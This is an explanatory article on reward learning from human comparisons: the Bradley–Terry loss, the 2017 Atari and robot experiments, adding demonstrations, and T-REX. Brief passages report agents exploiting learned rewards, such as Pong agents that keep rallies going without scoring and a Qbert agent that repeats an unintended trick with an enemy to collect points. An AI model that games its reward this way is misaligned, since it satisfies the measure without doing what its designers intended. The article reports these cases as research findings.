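# From ranked Atari play to language-model reward models: learning a reward from human comparisons

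## How can a ranking of behaviours be turned into a reward function?

Learning a reward from human comparisons is a machine-learning technique for tasks whose goal is easier to recognise than to write down. People look at two or more examples of behaviour and say which is better. A neural network, the reward model, learns to score each example so that the preferred ones get higher scores, and a second system then trains to maximise those scores. When used to train chatbots and other language models, the technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

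Researchers had tried learning rewards from comparisons on a small scale by 2011. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the idea up to deep neural networks and tested it on Atari video games and simulated robots. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced T-REX, a method that learns from ranked recordings of play, in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to compare pieces of text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. All three papers build on a 1952 formula that relates scores to the outcomes of paired comparisons.

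### Policies, rewards and returns

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. A policy is a rule, nowadays usually a neural network, that takes in the recent screen images and gives a probability to each joystick move. The reward is a number that arrives after every move. Here it is the points just won, so breaking a brick in the lowest rows brings 1 and a move that wins no points brings 0. A trajectory is the record of what the policy saw and did over a game or part of one, and a clip is a short piece of a trajectory. The return is the sum of the rewards in a trajectory or clip, so a clip in which the ball breaks two low bricks has a return of 2.

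Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with a high expected return. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition of return, a sum of rewards in which a discount factor makes later rewards count for less. Christiano and colleagues leave out the discount when they add up rewards over a clip, which in effect assumes that a viewer does not care when in the clip something good happens.

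Breakout has a built-in score, but many tasks do not, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, the two examples Christiano and colleagues use. An engineer could write a rough scoring formula in terms of a robot's sensors, but a policy that maximises it often fails to do what the engineer wanted.

### Inverse reinforcement learning and its ceiling

One older remedy is to find somebody who can already do the task. Inverse reinforcement learning takes recordings of attempts at the task (demonstrations) and infers a reward function that would explain them. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) describes a common form of the procedure. The algorithm guesses a reward function and computes the best policy under it. It then adjusts the reward so that the demonstration again has a higher return than every policy found so far, and repeats these steps until the policy matches the demonstration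 closely enough.

This always ranks the demonstrator's behaviour highest, which is fine if the demonstrator is an expert. But suppose a mediocre Breakout player breaks twenty bricks and then misses the ball. If a reward function ranks that game above every alternative, it cannot give a higher return to a policy that keeps the ball in play and clears the wall. Brown and colleagues call this a critical flaw of existing methods, which look for a reward that "justifies" the demonstrations even though the demonstrator may have pursued a good goal badly.

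Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a popular variant, loosens the requirement. It treats the demonstrator as picking trajectories at random, with probability proportional to the exponential of the return, so occasional mistakes do little harm. Brown and colleagues accept this but point out that the fitted reward still makes the demonstrations look near-optimal, which limits the learner to the demonstrator's level. They cite a 2008 proof by Syed and Schapire that a learner can be guaranteed to beat its demonstrator, but the proof requires prior knowledge of which features of a situation are good and which are bad, and that is much of what one would hope to learn.

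Demonstrations also leave the reward badly underdetermined because, as Yu and colleagues note, several rewards can explain the same behaviour. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's. A single ranked pair rules out this reward, because a zero reward gives both trajectories the same return and so cannot rank one above the other.

Learning from a ranking can also, in principle, produce behaviour better than the best example. If someone ranks a game with twenty broken bricks above a game with five, the reward function has to score the first game higher, but it can score other games higher still. Whether the learned reward still favours better play beyond the best example has to be tested by experiment. Ranking is also easier for the person, who only needs to recognise good behaviour. That matters for a robot with many joints and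 a body unlike a human one, which few people could steer through a demonstration.

### Why compare, when one could give marks?

Christiano and colleagues had people compare clips instead of marking each one out of ten, although a network could presumably learn to predict such marks. They chose comparisons mainly because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks and on new behaviours that had no built-in score.

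Christiano and colleagues give no figures on human consistency; that point rests on experience with annotators, the people who compare the clips. Their experiment on the question replaced the human with a program that knew the true reward. One version trained the reward model to predict a clip's total reward, and the other trained it to predict only which of two clips had the larger total. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots, probably because, they write, the size of the rewards varies a great deal, which makes exact totals hard to predict. On Atari, where they had reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, neither version was consistently better. The experiment therefore supports comparisons as a training signal where reward sizes vary widely.

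Ziegler and colleagues found the same with text. In early trials, people asked for an absolute number struggled to make fine distinctions consistently, and tests on synthetic tasks showed comparisons to be "almost as useful". The "almost" seems right, because a comparison doesn't record how much better one item is. The argument for using comparisons anyway is that people report that quantity poorly.

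In *Dialog Control via Preference-learning based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami (2012) describe two raters who agree about which conversations are better, but the harsh one gives a 3 where the lenient one gives a 6. Using only the order of the ratings removes this discrepancy, but not disagreement about quality. Their two annotators put pairs of conversations in the same order about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The conversations were all between competent human speakers, so they differed little in quality.

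### From a comparison to a probability

To train a network on comparisons, one needs a rule that connects the rewards it outputs to the answers people give. Suppose that each clip has some positive strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's share of their combined strength. Returns can be negative, so the return itself will not do as a strength, but its exponential is always positive. Write R(A) for the sum of the reward model's outputs along clip A. Then

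P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)]

and dividing top and bottom by exp R(A) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))].

This is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. In it, the logarithm of the odds that A is preferred equals the difference between the two returns. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other. Because only the difference matters, adding the same constant to both returns doesn't change the probability, so comparisons can't determine the reward's zero point.

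Fitting the model is a matter of maximum likelihood. For any setting of the network, the formula gives a probability to each answer that the annotators actually gave. If the answers are independent, multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole data set, and training adjusts the network to make that product as large as possible. It is more convenient to take logarithms and flip the sign, which turns the task into minimising

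loss = −Σ log P(the chosen clip is preferred to the other),

with the sum running over all comparisons. This is the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classifiers. The classes here are the two possible answers to the question of which clip the person picked. When an annotator calls two clips equally good, Christiano and colleagues count the answer as half a vote for each, and they discard pairs that the annotator could not compare.

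If the reward model currently gives two Breakout clips returns of 2 and 1, the gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. The loss for this comparison is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the person prefers the first clip and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if they prefer the second.

| Gap between the returns | Probability that the higher clip wins | Loss if the label agrees | Loss if it disagrees |
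|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 5.01 |

The top row is the all-zero reward from earlier, which has a loss of 0.69 on every pair. The bottom row shows that one careless click can produce a large loss when the model confidently predicts the opposite choice. Christiano and colleagues reduced this effect by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time.

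People label whole clips, not single frames, and the sum inside R(A) spreads each label's effect over the frames. Differentiating the loss shows that each comparison pushes the reward of every frame in the chosen clip up with strength 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice, and pushes the reward of every frame in the other clip down equally. In the example, the push is 0.27 when the label agrees with the model and 0.73 when it does not. The pushes roughly cancel for anything that appears equally in both clips, such as the background colour. Over many comparisons, the model learns to give a higher reward to things that appear more often in the chosen clips, such as a brick breaking.

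Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning uses the same exponential, but its denominator sums over every possible trajectory and, outside small problems, has to be estimated by sampling, whereas here the sum covers only two clips. Brown and colleagues point out that, once the rankings exist, learning the reward is therefore an ordinary two-class classification problem that can be solved without running the game.

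### Rankings, and the best of several

A full ranking of n items gives n(n−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four clips give six pairs and twelve give 66. Each pair can go into the loss as if an annotator had judged it directly, but the pairs are not independent evidence. In a ranking of twelve, the eleven comparisons between neighbours already imply the other 55, and an annotator who misplaces one item can get several pairs wrong.

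People can also pick a single favourite from a larger set. Luce's choice rule, of which Bradley–Terry is the two-item case, covers this by extending the denominator:

P(b is chosen from k items) = exp R(b) / [exp R(1) + … + exp R(k)].

The loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability of the actual choice. Ziegler and colleagues used this form with k = 4 (the loss as printed in their paper lacks its minus sign). They asked for the best of four texts because the annotator has to read and understand the prompt anyway, and four options make more use of that effort. If the reward model gives the four texts rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 0, their probabilities of being chosen are about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The odds of the first against the second are e to 1, as they would be if the annotator had seen only those two. One pick from four gives less information than a full ranking, since it fixes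 the order of three of the six pairs and leaves the other three texts unordered.

### Before deep networks

Most of the pieces of this method existed well before 2017. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag wanted to train swarm robots, which are hard to simulate well and whose behaviour humans cannot adequately demonstrate. Their robot tried out a policy, an expert ranked it against the earlier ones, and an algorithm fitted a scoring function to the ranking and used it to choose the next policy to try. A ranking of t policies gave t(t−1)/2 pairs, and in each pair the better policy had to score at least one unit above the worse, with a penalty for any shortfall. This loss came from support vector machines rather than Bradley–Terry probabilities. They tested the method in a simulated maze, where the expert was a program that preferred whichever run got closer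 to the goal or got there sooner. The robot reached the goal after showing the expert 39 policies on average, against 140 when the search used the expert's preferences directly, without a learned score.

A year later, the same group's APRIL reduced the number of questions by choosing which policies to show the expert. For each candidate policy, it estimated how much the expert's answer was likely to improve the best known policy, then demonstrated the candidate with the highest estimate. The expert said only whether that candidate was better than the previous best. Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on two small problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing drug doses for a simulated cancer patient, and it matched inverse reinforcement learning after about fifteen answers. Inverse reinforcement learning took about seven rounds on the first problem and two on the second, but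 it started from an expert demonstration. A program again supplied the preferences.

Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, replaced whole runs with pairs of short trajectories from the same starting state, arguing that short trajectories are easier to judge. They used the expert's answers to infer a target policy rather than a reward. They assumed that the expert has this policy in mind and prefers the trajectory closer to what it would have done, with an error rate that follows the normal curve rather than the logistic curve of Bradley–Terry. Selecting the questions carefully could greatly reduce the number needed. On the hill-climbing car, it took more than 500 random questions to match 50 selected ones. Here too, an automated expert answered the questions.

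Sugiyama and colleagues applied preference learning to conversation. Both Christiano and colleagues and Brown and colleagues cite the 2012 version of their method, *Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control*. Sugiyama and colleagues observed that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning treats all the training dialogues as equally good, so one must either imitate the mediocre ones or throw them away. They instead kept all the dialogues and learned from their ranking. The data consisted of 1,259 conversations between a speaker and an attentive listener. Two annotators rated each conversation on a seven-point scale for how far they would have felt heard in the speaker's place. Sugiyama (2016) describes the data more fully in *Building Open-domain Conversational Agent by Statistical Learning with Various Large-scale Corpora*.

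Seven hundred training sequences would give 244,650 pairs. Sugiyama and colleagues kept the 149,515 whose ratings differed by at least two points. They trained the reward on one annotator's ranking and tested it on the other's. The rank correlation was 0.200, compared with 0.211 between the two annotators. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, trained only on the better-rated conversations, had a correlation of −0.001. The learned reward therefore predicted the second annotator's ranking about as well as the first annotator's ranking did, but the two annotators agreed only weakly. The judgements in this study came from people, although no one had yet talked to a system trained on the learned reward.

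Hand-specified descriptions of behaviour limited all this work. Wilson and colleagues built their policies on features that a person had chosen, such as powers and products of the car's position and speed. Sugiyama and colleagues reduced every utterance to one of 32 hand-defined tags, such as "question" or "sympathy", so their method could not distinguish a thoughtful question from an absurd one with the same tag. They acknowledged that it could not deal with what people actually said.

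Akrour and colleagues obtained the features in APRIL by automatically clustering the robot's sensor and motor readings, so Christiano and colleagues' description of these features as hand-coded too is not quite accurate. Akrour and colleagues described a trajectory by the share of time it spent in each cluster, and scored it with a weighted sum of those shares. The approach worked for a robot with eight infrared sensors and two motors. But the number of clusters grows exponentially as the clustering gets finer, which Akrour and colleagues named as their main limitation in 2011, and an Atari screen has far more inputs, at 33,600 pixels. The score also ignores the order in which things happen.

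In both papers, Akrour and colleagues also suggested learning preferences over fragments of trajectories, since an expert may like or dislike a trajectory because of one fragment. Christiano and colleagues later showed people clips one or two seconds long. For the Atari games, their reward model was a deep network that took the screen images as input, without hand-made features.

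## How did agents learn Atari games from human comparisons?

Christiano and colleagues trained each Atari agent for 50 million steps. At fifteen steps a second, that is more than 900 hours of play, far too much for anyone to watch and score. Instead, people compared about 5,500 pairs of clips per game, which took roughly five hours. Those clips totaled about 275,000 steps, or about half of one percent of the agent's experience. A reward model learned from the comparisons and then supplied a reward for every step, including those nobody had watched.

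### Three processes running at once

The system consists of three processes. In the first, the policy plays the game, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the sum of the predicted rewards. The second takes pairs of short clips from this play and sends them to a person, who chooses between them. The third fits the reward model to the person's choices, using the cross-entropy loss described above, and sends the updated model back to the first process. The processes run asynchronously, so the agent keeps playing while the person decides.

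The reward changes while the policy is learning from it, so Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient algorithms, which directly raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and had already worked with changing rewards in earlier research. They used advantage actor-critic (A2C) for Atari and trust region policy optimisation for the robots. They kept the usual settings except for a bonus for varied behaviour on the robot tasks, because a policy that keeps repeating the same behaviour may never try the actions that the changed reward favours. They also rescaled the learned rewards to a fixed average and spread.

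The annotator watches two Atari clips side by side, each lasting 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds, and has four buttons to choose from: left is better, right is better, it's a tie, and can't tell. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) shows these buttons in a screenshot.

The annotators for the main experiments were mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They had instructions to play the game themselves for five minutes and then pick the clip "in which better things happen". In Breakout, hitting the ball with the paddle and breaking blocks were good, and letting the ball fall was bad. Contractors had to judge only what happened in the clip and ignore the agent's remaining lives and current level. This fits the formula, which counts only the rewards inside each clip. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. Christiano and colleagues estimated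 that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and that computing for one Atari run cost about $25. They concluded that further savings in human time would soon bring little benefit.

The first 500 comparisons use clips of an untrained policy pressing buttons at random. The reward model trains on these before the policy starts learning, because an arbitrary reward could teach the policy behavior it cannot later unlearn. The labelling rate then falls roughly in proportion to 5 million/(T + 5 million), where T is the number of frames played, so it halves after 5 million frames and reaches a tenth of its initial value after 45 million.

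The schedule provides enough labels early on to give the policy a usable reward, and saves others for situations it reaches only as it improves. A beginner at Breakout never gets the ball behind the wall, so the first 500 labels don't cover that situation. Asking for comparisons of the policy's current behaviour throughout training is called online querying. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the labels at the start, some Pong agents learned to keep a rally going forever without trying to score.

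### What the reward model sees

The Atari reward model takes the four most recent screen images as input, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Four images in a row show whether a ball is rising or falling, which a single image would not. The images pass through four convolutional layers, which detect small visual patterns across the whole image, then through a layer of 64 units to a single output, the reward. The policy receives the same images. The reward model does not receive the agent's joystick moves.

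Atari games display the score on the screen, and a network could learn to read it, so Christiano and colleagues painted the score area black in all seven games. They also hid the count of enemy ships in BeamRider, a shooting game, and the speedometer in Enduro, a racing game.

A few thousand comparisons is very little data for a network that learns from raw pixels. The reward model typically processed one label for every ten steps of play, which comes to about 900 passes per label over a full run. To keep it from memorising the labels, Christiano and colleagues held back part of the data and penalised large weights in the network. They adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on the held-back comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the others. They also trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels on the policy's current play had enough influence. By the end of a run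 with 5,500 labels, the comparisons of random play had long been out of the training data.

They trained an ensemble of three such networks, each on its own random resample of the labels, and used the average of their rescaled outputs as the reward. To choose which pairs to send for comparison, the system drew ten times as many candidates as it needed, had each network predict the person's choice, and selected the pairs on which the predictions varied most. The person's answer will probably add little if all three networks predict the same choice, but if they disagree, any clear answer corrects at least one of them.

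### Robots, seven games and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues began with eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged hopper or a four-legged "ant" move to the right. With 700 human comparisons, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The researchers also ran versions in which a program that knew the true reward compared the clips instead. Depending on the task, a human comparison was between half as useful and just as useful as one from the program. The exception was the ant task, where human comparisons worked clearly better, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. With 1,400 comparisons from the program, the learned reward produced slightly better results than the true one, possibly because it also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to reward, which makes learning easier.

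The seven Atari games were harder. In BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on only 3,300 comparisons labelled by the program performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true score. In Seaquest, a submarine game, and Qbert, in which a character hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks, they learned more slowly but eventually got near that level. In Space Invaders and Breakout they never reached it, though the Space Invaders agent often cleared the first level and the Breakout agent scored about 20 points, or 50 with enough labels.

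Agents trained on human labels mostly did as well as those trained on the program's labels, or slightly worse. In many games, 5,500 human labels worked about as well as 3,300 from the program. Christiano and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap: mistakes, inconsistency between contractors working on the same run, and contractors labelling in bursts, which concentrated the labels on a narrow part of the agent's training. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, the agent trained on human labels did better than one trained on the true score with the same kind of algorithm. A car that steers at random hardly ever overtakes anyone, so the true score gives the agent almost nothing to learn from, but the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

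Leike and colleagues write more bluntly that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout. That seems too harsh for the agents trained on the program's labels, which improved in both games, but it may be fair for the human-labelled runs.

Each human-labelled result comes from a single run, while the other Atari curves average three runs and the other robot curves five. This is a weakness because reinforcement learning results vary a lot with the random starting point. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) describes an eight-month attempt to rebuild the system. Settings that had once trained a dot to move to the centre of a square turned out to work only one time in three. A fault in the scaling of rewards and pixels also stopped the agents from learning for a couple of months, even though the reward model predicted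 preferences well throughout. Accurate predictions of the comparisons therefore didn't guarantee that a policy could learn from the reward. Small differences between human and program labels in the original results probably don't mean much, although a large one, as in Enduro, is harder to attribute to chance.

To try the method on goals with no built-in score, Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons to teach the hopper to do backflips, landing upright each time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that this took less than an hour of a person's time and about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand, but they judged the resulting flip much less elegant. With 800 comparisons they taught a two-legged robot to run on one leg, and with about 1,300 they taught an Enduro car to stay level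 with the other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background scenery confused it. The researchers gave the feedback for all three behaviours themselves, so these results show what the method can learn from people who understand it well.

### Which parts of the design mattered

Christiano and colleagues removed features of their method one at a time to find out which were necessary, with the program supplying the labels. The test of comparisons against numerical scores, discussed earlier, was one of these experiments.

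On the robot tasks, comparing single frames gave much worse results than comparing the same number of 1.5-second clips. Longer clips were more useful to the reward model per comparison but less useful per frame, since one answer had to cover everything in the clip. With very short clips, annotators spent most of their time working out what they were looking at. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew in proportion to the length of the clip. Christiano and colleagues aimed for the shortest clips in that proportional range.

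Choosing questions by disagreement mattered much less. In some tasks it gave worse results than choosing pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues called it a crude approximation and wrote that, ideally, one would ask the question whose answer has the highest expected value, which is close to what APRIL had done on small problems in 2012. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) dropped the ensemble because it did no better than random choice and slowed down the reward model's updates.

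Later experiments mostly had similar results. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robots on the preferences of several scripted teachers. Clip length mattered more than the choice of pairs, which brought only a modest gain. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared three selection rules across five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, with 60 questions per task. Only one rule, expected information gain, did at least as well as random choice with all five. It favours pairs whose answer should narrow down the reward model's weights, and gives a low value to pairs that are merely too close to call. So choosing questions carefully can help when labels are very scarce, but disagreement alone is not a reliable basis for choosing them.

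The case for selecting pairs looks even weaker with language models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports negligible gains over random choice when selecting pairs of answers for models of up to 7 billion parameters. Selection also made each round of training take about 20 times as long, though it prevented some training runs of one small model from collapsing. The selection rule favored varied answers and large gaps in estimated reward, so the study did not directly test selection by disagreement between reward models.

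People still compare Atari clips in current research. For *OPRIDE* (2026), fifteen people with gaming experience each made 50 comparisons per game in five games, and the method did better than its competitors in all five. It learns offline, from play recorded in advance. It chooses carefully which comparisons to request, but it also changes how the policy learns, so the Atari result does not show how much the choice of comparisons contributed.

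### Imitate first, then learn from comparisons

Ibarz and colleagues, who included several members of the 2017 team, wanted to fix two weaknesses of learning from comparisons alone. An untrained agent plays so badly that its clips give people little worth comparing. Each comparison also carries at most one bit of information, so an annotator who labels 750 pairs an hour can convey only a few hundred bits an hour. They therefore added recordings of a person playing well, which contain far more information. An expert game tester played three to nine games of each title. For Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game set in an underground maze, the recordings total about 20 minutes, while 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours.

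Training went through these steps:

1. The policy learns to imitate the demonstrations.
2. It plays on its own, and the annotator compares 500 pairs of clips from this play.
3. As an option, the system adds 1,000 automatic labels. It pairs each of the 1,000 clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and records the demonstration as the better one.
4. The reward model trains on all these labels.
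5. The policy trains on the demonstrations again, now with rewards from the reward model.
6. The policy plays 100,000 steps and learns from the predicted rewards, the annotator compares some randomly chosen new clips, and the reward model trains on the enlarged set of labels. This cycle repeats 500 times.

The policy is a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future return of each joystick move and usually picks the move with the highest estimate. It learns from a large store of past play, and the system recomputes the rewards with the current reward model each time it uses them. The demonstrations stay in the store permanently. An extra loss term trains the network to value the expert's move above every other move by a fixed margin, so the policy keeps imitating the expert throughout training while also learning from the reward.

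In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents first to imitate people and then to optimise a reward learned from human comparisons, an order that developers later made familiar with chatbots. Earlier systems had also followed imitation with reinforcement learning. AlphaGo, the Go program that DeepMind described in 2016, had started from human games, and Ibarz and colleagues took their policy training from an existing method that used demonstrations together with the true game score. They replaced that score with a learned reward so that the same sequence could work on a task that has no score.

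They tested nine games. Six came from the earlier experiments, and the other three, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, require an agent to explore for a long time before it scores any points. The full schedule had 6,800 labels, with 500 at the start and 6,300 at a falling rate during training. Reduced schedules had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels. A program with access to the game's score provided most of the labels, including all those used to produce the scores below.

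| Game | Demonstrator's average | Comparisons only | Demonstrations, comparisons and automatic labels | Demonstrations and true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | no gain from extra labels | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
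| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, and about 1,000 comparisons were enough in seven of the nine games. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. Using only a fifth of the demonstrations, usually one playthrough, still gave a significant improvement.

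Ibarz and colleagues count their agents as strictly superhuman in two games, Pong and Enduro. The human score was not very high in Pong, where the demonstrator lost by eight points on average and never won a game. In most of the other games the agents stayed far below the demonstrator even when they trained on the true score, so the learned reward can't be the main reason for the low scores in BeamRider and Qbert. Hero and Breakout are exceptions, because agents trained on the true score did more than three times as well in those games. Seaquest is another exception. The agents never learned to surface for air there, largely because the experimenters had removed the signal that a game was over.

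The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm also had a large effect. Using only comparisons, DQN scored 1,600 in Enduro, where the 2017 algorithm had scored 0 with program labels. DQN also scored higher in Breakout (100 against 20) but lower in BeamRider (3,000 against 10,000). So in some of the 2017 failures, the reward was probably reasonable but the algorithm failed to exploit it.

In one set of runs, contractors labeled the comparisons instead of the program. Their labels led to better play than the program's in BeamRider and similar play in most games, but clearly worse play in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The worse results came partly from the contractors' mistakes and partly from their attempts to steer the agent by favoring behavior that the game does not reward.

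### Why the demonstrations helped in some games and hurt in others

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down ladders, avoid a skull and fetch a key before scoring any points, and an agent that presses buttons at random almost never does this. Without demonstrations, nearly every pair shows two clips without points, so the program labels it a tie. A reward model trained on ties learns to give everything the same reward, and labelling more such pairs does not help. An agent that starts by imitating the expert reaches places where it can score, so some clips contain points and others do not, and the reward model can learn from comparisons between them.

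Private Eye, a detective game with similarly rare points, shows that a good starting policy may not be enough. Adding comparisons to the demonstrations made the agent much worse than pure imitation, unless the automatic labels were also used. The early reward model had probably learned so little from the few informative pairs that following it led the policy away from the expert's good play. The automatic labels train the reward model from the start to rate the expert's clips above the agent's. With them, the agent scored 52,000, more than an agent trained with the same demonstrations and the true score.

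These automatic labels rest on the assumption that any moment of the expert's play is better than any moment of the agent's early play. In Breakout, they lowered the agent's score. Strong players dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it and breaks many bricks, but the demonstrator never did this.

In Enduro, the expert demonstrator averaged 641 points, and agents that learned from comparisons alone reached 1,600. The game gives points continuously, so an agent can find them without an expert. Agents that also learned from demonstrations beat the expert but did worse than agents trained on comparisons alone, because the extra loss term kept favouring the expert's moves long after the agent could have found better ones. Ibarz and colleagues tested this explanation by gradually removing the term during training. Scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's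 Revenge and Private Eye.

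## How did T-REX learn from ranked demonstrations and do better than the best of them?

T-REX, short for trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation, starts from a dozen or so recordings of poor play, ranked from worst to best. Brown and colleagues looked for a reward that gives higher totals to higher-ranked recordings, rather than one that treats the demonstrations as optimal play, and then trained an agent to maximise that reward. All the feedback comes before the agent plays its first game. The recordings need to show only the screen, not the joystick moves, and the ranking can come from pairwise judgements, ratings on a scale or any other source.

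### From twelve recordings to 6,000 pairs of clips

Brown and colleagues needed demonstrations of known and mostly low quality. For each Atari game, they trained an agent on the true score with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient algorithm, and saved the policy at regular intervals. They then recorded 12 full games by these half-trained policies and ranked them by score, which gives 66 correct pairwise comparisons. The rest of the procedure goes as follows:

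1. Pick two of the 12 recordings at random.
2. Cut a clip of 50 to 100 observations from a random place in the worse recording.
3. Cut a clip of the same length from the better recording, starting no earlier in its game than the first clip did.
4. Label the clip from the better recording as the preferred one.
5. Collect 6,000 such pairs and fit the reward model to them with the cross-entropy loss.
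6. Freeze the reward model and train a new agent on its output with PPO for 50 million frames.

The reward model is close to the one Ibarz and colleagues used. Besides the score, Brown and colleagues blanked out the number of lives and other indicators that could reveal the ranking, such as the oxygen meter in Seaquest and the inventory in Hero.

Cutting the recordings into clips turns the 66 comparisons into many more training examples. A recording of 1,000 observations contains 951 clips of length 50, and two such recordings give about 450,000 pairings that satisfy the rule about starting points. All 66 pairs of recordings would give about 30 million possible training examples. These examples overlap heavily and all derive from one ranking of 12 games, so the 6,000 used carry much less information than 6,000 separate judgements would.

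Some of the labels are also wrong. Suppose the better of two Breakout games scored 30 points and the worse one 10. A clip from the better game may show the player missing the ball, while a clip from the worse game shows two bricks breaking. Anyone who saw only the clips would prefer the second, but the first is labeled better because its game scored higher. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues didn't make this kind of error because they judged the clips themselves. T-REX can tolerate a fair number of these errors because better games have more good moments, so the labels are right more often than wrong and the errors partly cancel.

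The rule about starting points removes one source of bad labels. Without it, the opening of a good Breakout game, with the wall still intact, could be labeled better than the end of a poor game in which ten bricks are gone. Brown and colleagues found that the rule improved the results, and they suggest that it also encourages a reward that rises as the game progresses. Consistent with this, the Breakout reward model gave its highest reward to a screen with many bricks missing and its lowest to one with none missing. The game gives points once for each brick, whereas the learned reward seems to give reward at every moment the wall is damaged. A policy can still collect that reward only by breaking bricks and staying alive.

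In Enduro, agents trained with a reward learned from short clips scored no points. For that game, Brown and colleagues compared whole recordings instead, keeping only one frame in every three to six.

### Results in eight games

| Game | Best demonstration | Average demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 1,332 | 686 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 14.5 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 40 | 587 |
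| Hero | 13,235 | 6,742 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −15.6 | −2 |
| Qbert | 800 | 627 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 373 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 333 | 1,033 |

Agents trained with T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, and in four of them they more than doubled its score. These scores are somewhat inflated because Brown and colleagues trained three agents per game and reported only the best one's average score over 30 plays. In Pong, even the best agent lost on average.

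Brown and colleagues also tested two imitation methods. Behavioural cloning from observation infers the demonstrator's moves from the images and copies them. It did worse than the average demonstration in every game. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy until a second network can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's. GAIL beat the average demonstration only in Space Invaders. Both were weak baselines, since earlier research had found that inverse reinforcement learning methods failed on Atari even with near-optimal demonstrations.

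The Space Invaders reward model gives some direct evidence of extrapolation. Of the recorded screens that Brown and colleagues searched, the one with the highest predicted reward showed every alien destroyed and the player's barriers intact. None of the demonstrations had got that far. In Hero, the screen with the highest predicted reward was hard to interpret, and the agent scored nothing. Brown and colleagues blame this on poor extrapolation and the complexity of the game, in which the player must get through a maze while blowing up walls, rescuing people and killing enemies.

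The huge Qbert score is misleading. The learned reward correlated poorly with the true score in that game. Brown and colleagues found that the agent had learned a trick that was in none of the demonstrations. It made Coily, an enemy that chases the player, jump off the edge of the pyramid, and it could repeat this for more points.

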